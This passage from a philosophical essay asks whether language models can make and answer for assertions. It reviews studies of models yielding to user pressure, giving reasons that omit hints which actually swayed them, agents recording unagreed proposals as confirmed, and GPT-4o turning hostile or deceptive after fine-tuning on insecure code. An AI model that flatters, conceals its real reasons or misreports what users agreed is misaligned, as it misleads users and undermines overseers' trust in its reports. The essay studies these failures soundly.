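| OLMo-2 7B | 256 | 16.9% | 27.3% | +1.2 points |
| OLMo-2 7B | 1,024 | 19.7% | 33.7% | +2.2 points |

Whether the challenge helps overall depends on how often the model was right to begin with. If a is the share of first answers that were right, c the share of wrong answers it corrects and k the share of right answers it abandons, then:

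- change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Qwen3-4B got 66 per cent of the questions right at first. With the longer reply, it corrected 43.2 per cent of its wrong answers, which raised its score by about 14.7 points, but it also gave up 13.6 per cent of its right answers, which lowered its score by about 9 points. At these rates, the challenge would have lowered its score overall if more than 76 per cent of its first answers had been right.

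Each question had four options, so a model that dropped every wrong answer and guessed among the other three would correct about a third of its errors. Qwen3-4B corrected more than that and kept most of its right answers, so it was not just switching at random. When it had room to work through the question again, it responded to the challenge partly by checking its answer.

Still, these are small models, and "Are you sure?" is a mild challenge. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested the much stronger GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They added a wrong answer to factual questions that the models could answer correctly, and varied its supposed source. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than the user, and they followed a source more often if the prompt gave it a better track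 record. When the user and a more credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answers mostly sided with the source.

Shapira and colleagues told models that only an independent grader would see their answers, and this made little difference to how much the models agreed with the user. This is some evidence against the complaint that models have learned only to give answers people will like, since a model that agrees with the user to please her should agree less when she cannot see its answer. The models seem to treat what the user says as evidence and give it too much weight. For an inferentialist, that is a better kind of mistake than flattery because it is a mistake about what entitles someone to a claim.

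Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s show people making both kinds. He asked people to compare the lengths of lines after several actors had given the same wrong answer, and they went along with the actors about 37 per cent of the time. When they answered alone, they hardly ever made a mistake. Some said afterwards that they had come to doubt their own eyes, and others said that they had not wanted to stand out. They conformed much less when they could write their answers privately. So an audience seems to have affected Asch's subjects more than it affected the models, although a room full of strangers puts more pressure on a person than a line in a prompt puts on a model.

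Standing firm is not always good either. Shapira and colleagues also ran a version in which the model had got half of the questions wrong, and for those the suggestion was the right answer. Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of suggestions from the user and 98 per cent of those from a credible source, while Opus 5 adopted 21 and 27 per cent. A model that accepted every right suggestion and rejected every wrong one would adopt 50 per cent from either source. By this measure, Sonnet 5 gives way too easily, and Opus 5 must have rejected many good corrections.

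Training models not to yield to pressure often makes them less responsive to good evidence too. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep right answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, Llama 3.1 8B abandoned right answers 33 points less often, but it also corrected wrong answers about 50 points less often when given good evidence against them. Training it on both skills together fixed the problem in this case, but not in every other. Shapira and colleagues found a possible explanation in two older models, which is that the same weights may affect both behaviours. When they set to zero 1,000 weights that helped make the models yield to users, the models also became less responsive to credible sources, even when the sources were right.

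Bad arguments pose a different problem from bare insistence. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems with the wrong answer that people typically give, and sometimes added a fallacious argument for it. DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen 3.5 Plus were among the best models on the plain problems but became highly vulnerable to the wrong answer when the argument was included. Gemini 3 Flash held up best. One could argue that only a system that responds to reasons can be misled by bad ones. A sceptic would answer that the argument just adds more text pointing towards the wrong answer. Researchers could test these two explanations by comparing the effects of a good argument and a bad one of the same length.

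A good objection usually identifies a specific mistake. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) summarises research showing that models struggle to correct themselves unaided but often can when told where the mistake is. This fits Brandom's view that a proper challenge makes a claim of its own. But telling a model the answer is not the same as giving it a reason. *Not One Belief* (2026) separates the effect of a user's disagreement from that of the alternative answer she proposes, and finds that the proposed answer accounts for almost all of the effect on short factual questions.

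Models that act as agents also change their answers when challenged. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), models changed 4 to 11 per cent of their answers when asked "Are you sure?" and 15 to 34 per cent when given false counter-claims. OpenAI's o3, since superseded, abandoned correct judgements in 18 per cent of trials.

### Sounding more or less committed

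Other people can keep score only if they can tell what a speaker is claiming. OLMo-2 7B, one of Lee's models, opened 80 per cent of its longer replies with a concession such as "You're right", but it abandoned only about 20 per cent of its right answers. A user who read only the first line would think it had withdrawn a claim that it went on to repeat. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) also found, in several languages, that models often used agreeable or indirect phrasing when they corrected users' false statements. In a study with 300 crowdworkers, the phrasing affected how well the corrections worked.

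Models can also sound more committed than they are entitled to be. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, draws on Brandom to measure this. If a speaker puts a claim more strongly than her grounds allow, her hearers will rely on it too heavily in their own reasoning. Bakhshi's measure counts rhetorical devices, such as lists of three, and compares them with phrases that indicate how well supported a claim is, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". He distinguishes these phrases from "performed hesitancy", such as calling a question deeply complex, which sounds cautious without specifying what is uncertain.

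He applied the measure to 225 argumentative texts, a third each by human experts, other human writers and four language models (GPT-5.1, DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). The models used lists of three nearly twice as often as the experts and made a show of hesitancy twice as often as the human writers. Their rhetoric also exceeded their signs of support by a significantly larger margin.

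The measure doesn't check whether a claim is true or what evidence supports it, so a plainly worded falsehood would score better than a vivid statement of a well-established fact. The prompt also told the models to engage honestly with uncertainty, which may have encouraged some of the empty hedging. Bakhshi has shown that these models write in an overcommitted style, but showing that they claim more than they are entitled to would require comparing their claims with the evidence.

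### Are the stated reasons the real ones?

The model that added 36 and 59 by one method and described another still gave a sound justification. But if a speaker's stated reasons have nothing to do with why she holds a claim, refuting them may not change her mind, and then there is little point in asking her for reasons.

Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 worked examples in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible arguments for it that almost never mentioned the pattern. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) added hints about the answer to questions for models that reason at length before answering, and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per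 cent.

All four models have since been superseded, but researchers still worry about the problem. Zheng and colleagues, whose study uses 2026 models, treat written reasoning as further behaviour to explain, not as a record of how a model reached its verdict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava argued in 2026 that the tests with hints are too strict, because written reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. Similarly, a juror might truthfully say that the fingerprints convinced her without mentioning that the prosecutor's confidence made her look at them more carefully.

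Written reasoning also seems to affect whether a model keeps its answer. *Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) found that reasoning made models less likely to yield to a user, and that it protected right answers better than wrong ones, though it can also mask the yielding that remains. Lee's study contains more direct evidence. He trained a simple classifier on Qwen3-4B's internal state just after the challenge, before the model had written any reply, using cases where its first answer was wrong. He then used the classifier to predict when the model would abandon a right answer. It improved on predictions from the model's initial confidence when replies were short, but added nothing when they were long. The internal state was the same in both conditions, so what the model wrote before its final answer must have affected that answer.

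People do not reliably report their own reasons either. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned position, and nearly all denied that it could have affected their choice. Nobody concluded that the shoppers were incapable of giving reasons. Counting how often a model reports using a hint also doesn't show whether its answer would change if its stated reason were refuted.

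### Keeping a retraction in force

A speaker who withdraws a claim has to go on treating it as withdrawn. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) tested whether models do this, using conversations in which a user proposes a change to a task and then adopts or rejects it. Ten models made new errors on tasks they could do without the proposal. In about 60 per cent of the errors made after the user rejected the change, the model's final response included it anyway. In about 31 per cent of the errors made after the user adopted it, the response included the old version. These percentages are shares of the errors, not of all the answers, so they don't measure how often the models went wrong.

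A system may also be given a correction and still use the old version. In *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, an older model, about facts that had changed, and supplied text retrieved from its memory. Increasing this text from 64 to 512 tokens reduced accuracy from 45 to 32 per cent, although the text always included the newest statement. Most of the errors came on questions where the text also included an obsolete version. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) describes agents that recognise a newer memory but still let the old one influence their answer.

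People do this too. In 1994 Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. An early report said there were cans of paint and gas cylinders in a closet, and a later one said the closet had been empty. Many readers who remembered the correction still blamed the paint when they explained the smoke.

Withdrawing a claim properly also means withdrawing what depended on it, as Mina should have withdrawn her claim that someone was serving in the pharmacy. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a test for software agents, treats this as a different skill from using the newest fact. An agent may learn that a setting has changed and update the file that mentions it, but fail to update another file calculated from the old value.

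Agents with memory across sessions can also misrecord what a user has agreed to. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) examined what two agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored after past conversations. When the agents stored a proposal of their own that the user had never responded to, they recorded it as confirmed information or as a fact about the user 86 to 100 per cent of the time. If an agent suggests flying to Lisbon in May and the user changes the subject, the agent may, a month later, book around a trip she never agreed to. In Brandom's terms, the agent attributes to the user a commitment she has not undertaken, so it fails to keep score on other people as well as on itself.

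Engineers can address some of this by having agents keep better records. In *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (2026), an agent writes down its claims, its evidence and its confidence before it reads the user's next message, so that it can compare a challenge with what it said and why. People use minutes and contracts for the same purpose, so needing a written record doesn't by itself show that the agent has no commitments.

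### One answer, challenged twice

Muhammad examines whether a model takes back a claim in its own voice, which these scores don't measure. In November 2025 he asked a Claude Sonnet model whether governments should ban AI boyfriends and girlfriends. It answered that such companions can give isolated people "genuine comfort" but also carry risks, and that regulation would be better than a ban.

He then asked the model to reconsider its position in terms of "emotional dependency", "manipulative targeting" and "commodification of intimacy". The model said these concerns strengthened the case for regulation but not for a ban, and pointed out that governments regulate social media without banning it. Muhammad objects that if companies are exploiting lonely people, the model should have explained why regulation is enough. Next, he told it to assume that long-term studies show that AI companions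 make people more withdrawn and harm their mental health. The model agreed that this would conflict with its earlier claims and said that a ban might be justified if the harm was severe and widespread. It never said that its claim about comfort had been false.

Muhammad concludes that the model described a revision without making one. The exchange can also be read another way, since he had stipulated the studies and "If that were so, I would reconsider" is a sensible reply to a stipulation. The finding is also compatible with the claim about comfort, just as cigarettes can both comfort smokers and harm them. A person who said both things about AI companions would have nothing to withdraw, although she might have to rethink the policy. A fairer test would give the model real evidence that it could check and that plainly ruled out its claim. Because this is a single exchange with a model that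 Anthropic has since replaced, it is more useful as an example of how to read an answer for its commitments than as evidence about language models in general.

### What could such tests show?

Psychologists distinguish competence, what someone is able to do, from performance, what she does on a particular occasion. Millière and Buckner apply this distinction to language models. A model can do well on a test because it has seen similar questions, and it can do badly for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. For example, the models Lee tested showed an ability to correct mistakes when they could write more, but not when their replies were short.

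Excellent scores on a fair test would not persuade someone who thinks that the norms are missing. Sambrotta could say that the model had become very good at predicting what a responsible speaker would say, and Fenoglio says that no behaviour could meet his criterion. But a critic who holds that no score could show that a machine has commitments cannot cite low scores, such as GPT-5.1's 3.5 per cent, as evidence that it lacks them. Simonelli identifies understanding with mastery of inferential roles. On this view, both successes and failures count as evidence, and a system may understand some subjects much better than others.

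People also conform, misreport their reasons and go on relying on claims they know to be false, so if these failures showed that models are not reasoners, they would show the same about people. Muhammad considers this objection and replies that human failures are lapses within a practice. Others can point out that a person has contradicted what she said earlier, and once she admits the conflict, the revision binds her from then on. He thinks that nothing binds Claude in this way and that readers supply most of the continuity between its answers.

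Part of that reply can be tested. Researchers can show a model its mistake, as someone might show the tired woman her missing carry, and see whether it agrees, repairs the claim and keeps to the repair in later sessions. Agreement alone would prove little, because a model that agrees with every correction will also agree with the sound ones. A better measure is the difference between how often it accepts sound corrections and how often it accepts unsound ones. That difference is unknown for Sonnet 5, which readily accepts suggestions, and for Opus 5, which is reluctant to, because Shapira and colleagues' figures combine right and wrong suggestions. If a model accepted sound corrections much more often than unsound ones, and continued to do so across sessions, that would be strong evidence that it can do what Brandom asks of a speaker who repairs her commitments, but it would not settle whether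 anyone is entitled to hold the model to those commitments.

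## Who holds the belief, and who answers for it, when a machine makes a claim?

A commitment needs someone who holds it. When Mina says the pharmacy is open, Tom knows whom to ask for a reason, whom to trust less if the claim is false, and who owes him a correction. Suppose a customer who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the chatbot on the pharmacy's website whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache, and the chatbot says she can. This is bad advice, because taking the two drugs together increases the risk of serious bleeding.

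The chatbot refers to the right drugs but makes a mistake about them. Poibeau argues in *Factuality Beyond Reference in LLMs* that a model can refer successfully and still produce falsehoods, and he draws on Brandom to shift attention to commitment and accountability. Somebody must then be accountable, and the customer could complain about the neural network, the conversation, the named character or the company.

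### What is the customer talking to?

Philosophers have recently begun to argue about which of these, if any, has a mind. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects one candidate, the trained network, meaning its structure and weights. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, report two of his reasons, that the network doesn't change during a conversation and that it behaves too differently across conversations to have a single coherent character. The difference in behaviour matters most for commitments. While the network is producing the bad advice for the customer, it may be warning a nurse elsewhere against the same two drugs. If the network were committed to both answers, it would contradict itself and have no way of noticing.

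A particular computer is not a good candidate either, since a company may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. Chalmers concludes that the user is talking to a virtual entity that is tied to the memory of one conversation and can survive a change of hardware.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch objects that almost nothing connects the steps of a conversation except the transcript, so the impression of a lasting partner is an illusion. The forum essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* disputes this, and Beckmann and Butlin answer his objection by describing how the models work. For each token it processes, a model computes and stores vectors that later steps can look up. When Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, predicts what follows the 101st token, it has 64,000 links of this kind to earlier tokens. Some of these links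 carry something like an intention. When Anthropic's Claude had to write a line that rhymed with one about grabbing a carrot, a feature for "rabbit" became active before the new line began and influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

A company may also switch to a different network halfway through a conversation. The new network can't use the old one's vectors, so it processes the transcript from the beginning and might choose a different rhyme. Chalmers thinks the user still has the same partner, while Beckmann and Butlin think one mind has replaced another. Inferentialists have their own reason to side with Chalmers, which is that commitments can pass from one person to another in a way that states of mind can't. When a pharmacist takes over from a colleague and reads in the notes that he recommended ibuprofen to someone on warfarin, she has none of his thoughts, but she does have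 to correct the advice.

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), Beckmann and Butlin propose that the character is what has a mind. On their view, the network only simulates characters, and a character has a mind if people can predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. They argue that a few characters are stable, in reply to the objection that a model can play any number of them and drop them at any moment. In one experiment they describe, GPT-4o gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions after researchers trained it on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. Models trained on secure code gave no such answers. The training seems to have moved the model towards a malicious character that it could already play. Beckmann and Butlin also cite evidence that a model's internal signal for whether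 a claim is true changes with the character it has adopted. If so, it makes little sense to ask what the network believes without specifying the character.

An agent with lasting memory might store the customer's complaint and take account of it next month, although such agents often keep poor records. The company that runs the chatbot lasts even longer. The table takes the questions Tom could ask about Mina and applies them to each candidate.

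| Candidate | Can someone challenge it? | Can it lose standing? | Can it make good an error? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trained network | Only through some conversation | Yes, as a product with a record of accuracy | No, its developers have to retrain it |
| One conversation | Yes, while it lasts | Only until the customer closes the page | It can withdraw the answer, but only while she is there |
| The character | Yes, in any conversation | Yes, if people come to distrust it everywhere | Only in the conversation where someone objects |
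| An agent with lasting memory | Yes, including weeks later | Yes, if its users keep track of its mistakes | It can correct the answer later and change what it does next |
| The company | Yes, but it may not know why the chatbot gave the answer | Yes | Yes, by correcting the answer, apologising or paying |

None of these candidates can do everything Mina can, though a better agent than today's might. The conversation can produce reasons but has no reputation once it ends, while the company, which does have a reputation, may be unable to give reasons. Still, a commitment can belong to a group whose members do different parts of the work. When a reader complains about a figure in a newspaper, the reporter explains where it came from, the editor prints a correction, and the paper's reputation suffers. This works because the complaint reaches the reporter. If the customer tells the chatbot that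 her doctor has forbidden ibuprofen, the chatbot may withdraw its answer, but the company may never hear about it and the next customer may get the same advice. If such objections reached the company and it changed the chatbot in response, the two would have a much better claim to be a single speaker.

### Do any of the candidates have beliefs?

People already talk as if chatbots believed things. Grzankowski and colleagues think this practice gives us some reason to attribute beliefs and knowledge to language models, as long as we understand these states in an undemanding way and are ready to change our minds. They are more cautious about consciousness. Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires".

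Philosophers who attribute beliefs to models often rely on prediction. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman examine the view that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Inferentialist scorekeeping works differently. To predict what the woman with a train to catch will do, we would say she believes that she will catch it, but a scorekeeper holds her to the conclusion that she will miss it. Similarly, the best prediction may be that the chatbot will keep recommending ibuprofen. But if it has also told the customer to avoid anything that increases bleeding, a scorekeeper would say that it ought to withdraw the recommendation.

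Within a single conversation, a chatbot can have something very like beliefs in the sense of claims that a speaker is disposed to avow. If it has told a customer that ibuprofen is safe for them, it will use that claim as a premise when the customer asks how many tablets to take. It has beliefs in the sense of commitments only if somebody can properly hold it to what it has said, and many philosophers deny that anybody can.

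### The testimony gap

Writers on the ethics of technology worry about a "responsibility gap", which opens when a machine does harm and no person had enough control over it to deserve the blame. Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that there is a similar gap in what machines tell people. Their argument can be set out in four steps:

1. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
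2. Asserting something is an action, by which a speaker takes responsibility for a claim.
3. So machines cannot assert anything or give testimony.
4. So a machine's output justifies a belief only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

Sparrow and Flenady think people overlook the gap because someone has usually vouched for a machine before anyone else relies on it. A patient trusts a blood-pressure monitor, for example, because a manufacturer and a regulator vouch for it. If someone vouches for a chatbot and, when challenged, can only reply that the machine said so, she has given an excuse, not a justification. They take this contrast from McDowell, who illustrated it with the tornado.

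The fourth step is too strong if it means that outputs nobody has vouched for are worthless as evidence. Sparrow and Flenady compare chatbots to Brandom's parrot, and a reliable parrot's squawk is evidence of something red whether or not anyone vouches for the bird. They accept that a person may observe over time that a machine is reliable and form beliefs on that basis, but they say that the responsibility is then hers. This differs from testimony. If someone doubts that the pharmacy is open, Tom can send them to Mina, who has to defend what she said. The customer can send a doubter to the chatbot, and it may produce a good argument, but on Sparrow and Flenady's account she still has to answer for relying on it.

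Sparrow and Flenady also think the community can judge whether a person is in a position to vouch for a machine, partly by her qualifications and record. The community may later withdraw its approval, just as a judge may overturn an earlier decision. It can also consider more than the machine's accuracy. If police use a program to justify arrests in a neighbourhood they have over-policed for years, residents can reasonably ask about that history as well as the program's error rate. Because any such approval can be revised, they say that people can plaster over the testimony gap but never close it.

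### Does answering for a claim take a body?

Sparrow and Flenady's own argument for the first premise is that a responsible agent must be capable of remorse and a fit object of punishment. People use a person's face and tone of voice to tell remorse from irritation at being caught, and nobody could say what it would mean for something like a filing cabinet to feel remorse. Sparrow and Flenady admit that this argument is controversial, but say that readers need only agree that machines are not full moral agents.

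But the main argument needs more than agreement about who is to blame for car crashes or deaths in war. Its first premise has to be that machines cannot answer even for their claims. An eight-year-old isn't a full moral agent, yet she can answer for a claim. If she tells the police which way a car went, they can ask how she knows, and trust her less if she has made things up before. Companies have no faces either, and people hold them to what they say. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that a company consists of people who can feel ashamed. That is true, but a customer who demands a correction from a pharmacy wants it whether or not anyone there feels ashamed.

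Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, don't mention bodies in their requirements. They think that a speaker must produce outputs whose function is to describe things, and that the people it deals with must be able to sanction it. A network that has only learned to continue text fails the first requirement. Developers may be able to meet it by training the network further for correctness, but Butlin and Viebahn think that such a model still fails the second. Löhr, in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, quotes a passage in which they consider what sanctions might require:

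- Others keep track of the speaker's credibility.
- The speaker is sensitive to this.
- Losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

The chatbots they discuss fail the last condition, because nothing is good or bad for a system without interests.

It isn't obvious that speakers have to meet this condition. In Brandom's game, sanctions show hearers whom to rely on and give speakers a reason to be careful. To know whom to rely on, hearers only need a record of speakers' past mistakes. People are careful partly because they mind being distrusted, but a machine might become more careful after a bad record without minding anything.

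The other two conditions are too easy to meet by themselves. A smoke alarm could become less sensitive whenever its owner pressed a button marked "false alarm", and nobody would think it was making claims. Unlike a speaker, it can't object that there really was smoke. So a loss of reputation seems the right kind of sanction if the speaker can dispute it and win its reputation back by giving reasons. This requires a speaker that lasts long enough to have a record and can take account of it, but not a body or pain. An agent with memory could meet that requirement, but a conversation that ends when the customer closes the page could not.

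The second premise also has critics. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari 2025) quotes Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller, who ask why an airport loudspeaker announcement is an assertion if an employee makes it but not if a computer does. Passengers seem to learn the gate number the same way from either. An inferentialist can reply that the difference appears when the gate is wrong and someone has to explain. But passengers would probably complain to the airline in both cases, which suggests that the airline made the claim.

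### Whose claim is it?

Several philosophers generalise this idea and treat machines as proxies. Philip Nickel argued in 2013 that responsibility for artificial speech lies with people or companies, or with nobody, and that holding a computer to its promises would be absurd. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel (2022) think programs perform speech acts on behalf of the engineers who designed them. Courts have reached a similar result about liability. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes how Germany's Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for commercial misstatements by its website's chatbot, and rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable because its chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip.

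Löhr accepts the proxy account for a simple voice assistant. If a customer orders chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. He then imagines a future Alexa that spends a year learning its owner's habits. It agrees to turn on the oven at six but doesn't. Amazon's technician finds no defect, because the assistant is supposed to make mistakes while it learns. Löhr thinks that Amazon is not responsible for the failure, since it could neither predict nor control it, and that this leaves only the assistant. He concludes that people must either broaden their idea of responsibility to include such machines, which he prefers, or admit that they have no words for what the machines are doing.

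Lack of control is a weaker excuse than Löhr suggests. A restaurant has to answer for what a trainee waiter tells a guest about nuts in the soup, even though nobody dictated his words. But the guest can also complain to the waiter, who made the claim. This supports Löhr's narrower point that a company's liability for a statement does not show that the company made it.

Other accounts deny that chatbots make full assertions. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne (2024) suggest that chatbots make "proto-assertions", like children starting to learn a language. Sambrotta rejects this because he thinks models lack even a partial grasp of the rules of inference. He also rejects the proxy account for ordinary conversations with chatbots, where it is rarely clear who the chatbot would be speaking for.

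Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, compares talking to a chatbot with make-believe. Users treat the output as if someone had said it, much as children treat a tree stump as a bear. Users can also learn from the output, as readers learn about whaling from a novel. Sambrotta uses this idea to explain what he calls "degenerate speech acts", which keep the outward form of assertion but suspend its commitments. J. L. Austin showed that a speech act can fail because its conditions are not met, as when someone with no authority pronounces a couple married. Sambrotta thinks a chatbot's assertions fail because there is no agent to undertake the commitment. The term "degenerate speech acts" describes how a chatbot's outputs can resemble assertions without being assertions, but it doesn't provide a separate reason to believe that there is no agent.

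Three of these accounts have different consequences for the customer on warfarin. On the proxy account, the pharmacy told her that she could take ibuprofen. She was as entitled to rely on this advice as if a pharmacist had given it at the counter, and the pharmacy has to withdraw it. But if she asks the reason for the advice, the staff may be unable to tell her, because none of them ever thought that the drugs were safe together.

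Butlin and Viebahn allow that people can use AI systems to make proxy assertions, so they could agree that the pharmacy made the claim, but they would deny that the chatbot did. If the chatbot's developers trained it to be correct, its answer had the function of describing how the drugs interact and performed that function badly. The pharmacy would then also be at fault in the way a shop is when it sells a thermometer that reads two degrees too low. If a later chatbot could lose credibility and be worse off as a result, the customer might have a complaint against the chatbot as well.

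On Mallory's account, she was treating the chatbot as if it were a pharmacist, and her mistake was acting on the answer without checking whether it was reliable outside the game. This seems hard on her, because the pharmacy put the chatbot on its website so that people would use its answers, while a novelist doesn't usually expect readers to act on what happens in a novel. Mallory also connects his account with how scientists learn from instruments, and that comparison suits her case better.

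The proxy account seems most plausible for this customer, largely because people expect a pharmacy's website to speak for the pharmacy. It is less plausible for someone who asks a general-purpose chatbot the same question. The company that runs the chatbot may never have taken a view on ibuprofen, and may have warned users not to rely on the chatbot for medical advice. Sambrotta's account fits that case better, unless the system can remember the mistake and answer for it.

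### Does failing to assert show a failure to understand?

Someone who can't take on commitments might still know what words mean. Almotahari argues that the two are harder to separate than they seem. He restates Haugeland's complaint that computers don't give a damn in terms of "discursive respect", which is a disposition to give proper weight to the other person's goal in a conversation and to act accordingly. His argument about assertion runs as follows:

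1. Being a cooperative speaker requires discursive respect.
2. Present-day language models are incapable of discursive respect.
3. So they are incapable of cooperative speech.
4. Making an assertion requires the ability to pass on knowledge in the way that speakers do when an assertion is fully successful.
5. That ability requires the ability to be a cooperative speaker.
6. So present-day language models cannot make assertions.

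Almotahari supports the second premise mainly by appealing to reciprocity. If two people are working together and one shows the other discursive respect, the other owes it in return. Someone who walks away while a friend is mid-sentence owes the friend an apology, but a user who closes a browser tab while a chatbot is answering owes the chatbot nothing. Almotahari concludes that the chatbot had no discursive respect for the user, or she would have owed it some. He suggests that she owes it none because disrespect cannot harm it.

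Almotahari then extends the argument to understanding, using an idea from the philosopher Michael Dummett. A person who could sort finished chess games into wins and losses, but didn't know that players try to win, would not fully understand winning. Similarly, Almotahari thinks understanding what it is for an English sentence to be true involves knowing how to use truth to regulate one's assertions. In his view, a speaker without discursive respect doesn't know how to do this. If models don't understand what it is for a sentence to be true, he asks, how can they know what it means? He presents this as a challenge rather than a proof, and he thinks inferentialists face it because they hold that anyone who understands a sentence's inferential role should be able to understand what would make it true.

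Almotahari considers the objection that a person can know how to do something she is unable to do, as when a violinist with an injured hand still knows how to play a sonata. He replies that the violinist only needs her hand to heal, whereas a model would have to gain something it has never had, a vulnerability that gives others a reason to treat it with respect.

The appeal to vulnerability makes the argument less convincing. A museum guide who couldn't be hurt by rudeness might still give proper weight to what his visitors wanted to know. If discursive respect is only the disposition that Almotahari defines, the fact that nobody owes a chatbot an apology doesn't show that it lacks this disposition. If discursive respect also requires vulnerability, models may well lack it, but it is unclear why the capacity to be hurt should help anyone understand truth. A swindler may respect nobody and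 still know how truth is supposed to govern what people say, and Almotahari accepts that bullshitters know this too.

A better test of whether the pharmacy's chatbot knows how truth governs assertion is to show it the evidence about warfarin and ibuprofen. If it knows this, it should withdraw its advice, stop using that advice as a premise, and refuse to repeat it to a customer who would like it to be true. Almotahari could reply that this shows only reliable behaviour. But his own argument that chatbots lack this knowledge depends on Dummett's account of what it takes to have a concept, and he concedes that one might reasonably prefer a different account.

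## Would other theories of meaning reach a different verdict?

Many philosophers prefer a different account of what it takes to have a concept, and some of them think that inferentialists set machines the wrong test, though they disagree about the right one. When the pharmacy's chatbot told the customer on warfarin that she could take ibuprofen, its sentence was false according to some theories, but according to others it meant nothing and so couldn't be false. Computer scientists are divided too. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 survey in which about half of the language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

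### Does a word need an intention behind it?

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words mean something only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models can't have them. In their main example, Sita says that a bat is stuck in the window, mistaking a piece of sports equipment for an animal. Everyone else can see what it is and assumes she means the sports equipment. Most people would still judge that what she said is false, so her intention must help determine what she said.

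Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend the point to every word, because any string of sounds could belong to endlessly many languages. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in British English, but it is about footwear in Canadian English. Sita doesn't have to put her intention into words, even to herself. She only needs to have a separate concept for each kind of bat, and to have spoken because of her concept of the animal.

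Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a language model has nothing comparable. It breaks text into tokens that often don't match units of meaning, and it encodes "bat" as the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat is meant. It learns to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict tokens. People read meaning into its outputs, as they might read a sentence in an ant's trail that happened to form letters. Hattiangadi and Schoubye call this "ersatz meaning" and accept that people can learn a lot from it.

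Hattiangadi and Schoubye's point about "bat" is true only of a model's first step. As Millière and Buckner explain, the list of numbers for each token starts out generic, and the network then adjusts it to the context, layer by layer. So "bat" in a sentence about caves can end up with different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about cricket, and the difference can affect what the model outputs next. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the numbers might still stand for anything, but so might the patterns of firing in Sita's brain, if one looked only at the patterns.

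An inferentialist would ask what follows from Sita's remark. If she is talking about an animal, she is committed to there being a mammal in the window, and others can hold her to that. Appealing to her intention doesn't remove this question, because the intention has content too, and something must make it about an animal. Hattiangadi raised the same kind of question against Brandom when she asked what made Emma's grasp of "blue" correct. She and Schoubye claim only that intentions are necessary for meaning, which doesn't commit them to explaining intentions. But if the best explanation of intentions turned out to be inferential, a machine that met the inferentialist's standard would have intentions too.

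Hattiangadi and Schoubye also deny that a conceptual role could make up for missing intentions, even for the word "and". A speaker may infer "A and B" from A together with B, and may infer either of them from "A and B". A language model might conform to these rules perfectly. But an electronic component called an AND-gate has the same structure, since its output is on exactly when both its inputs are on, and nobody thinks it means "and". An engineer who reads "off" as true and "on" as false can describe the same component as computing "or". They conclude that the rules give "and" its meaning only if A and B already express something true or false.

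Normative inferentialists agree with Hattiangadi and Schoubye that the pattern is not enough. For Hlobil and Brandom, "and" means what it does because nobody is entitled to accept A and B separately while rejecting "A and B", but a component isn't entitled to anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would add thoughts that already have content, while inferentialists would add a practice in which people can challenge one another's moves.

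### What can a speaker borrow?

Speakers rely on other people for much of what they mean. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss an example from Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen, in which Lucy reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. She tells her teacher, who knows that Gödel proved it. Lucy had never heard of Peano before, and her only belief about him is false, but she still refers to him when she uses his name. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that a name refers to someone because of its history in a community, whatever the speaker knows. If so, a model trained on the community's writing may be able to refer to Peano too.

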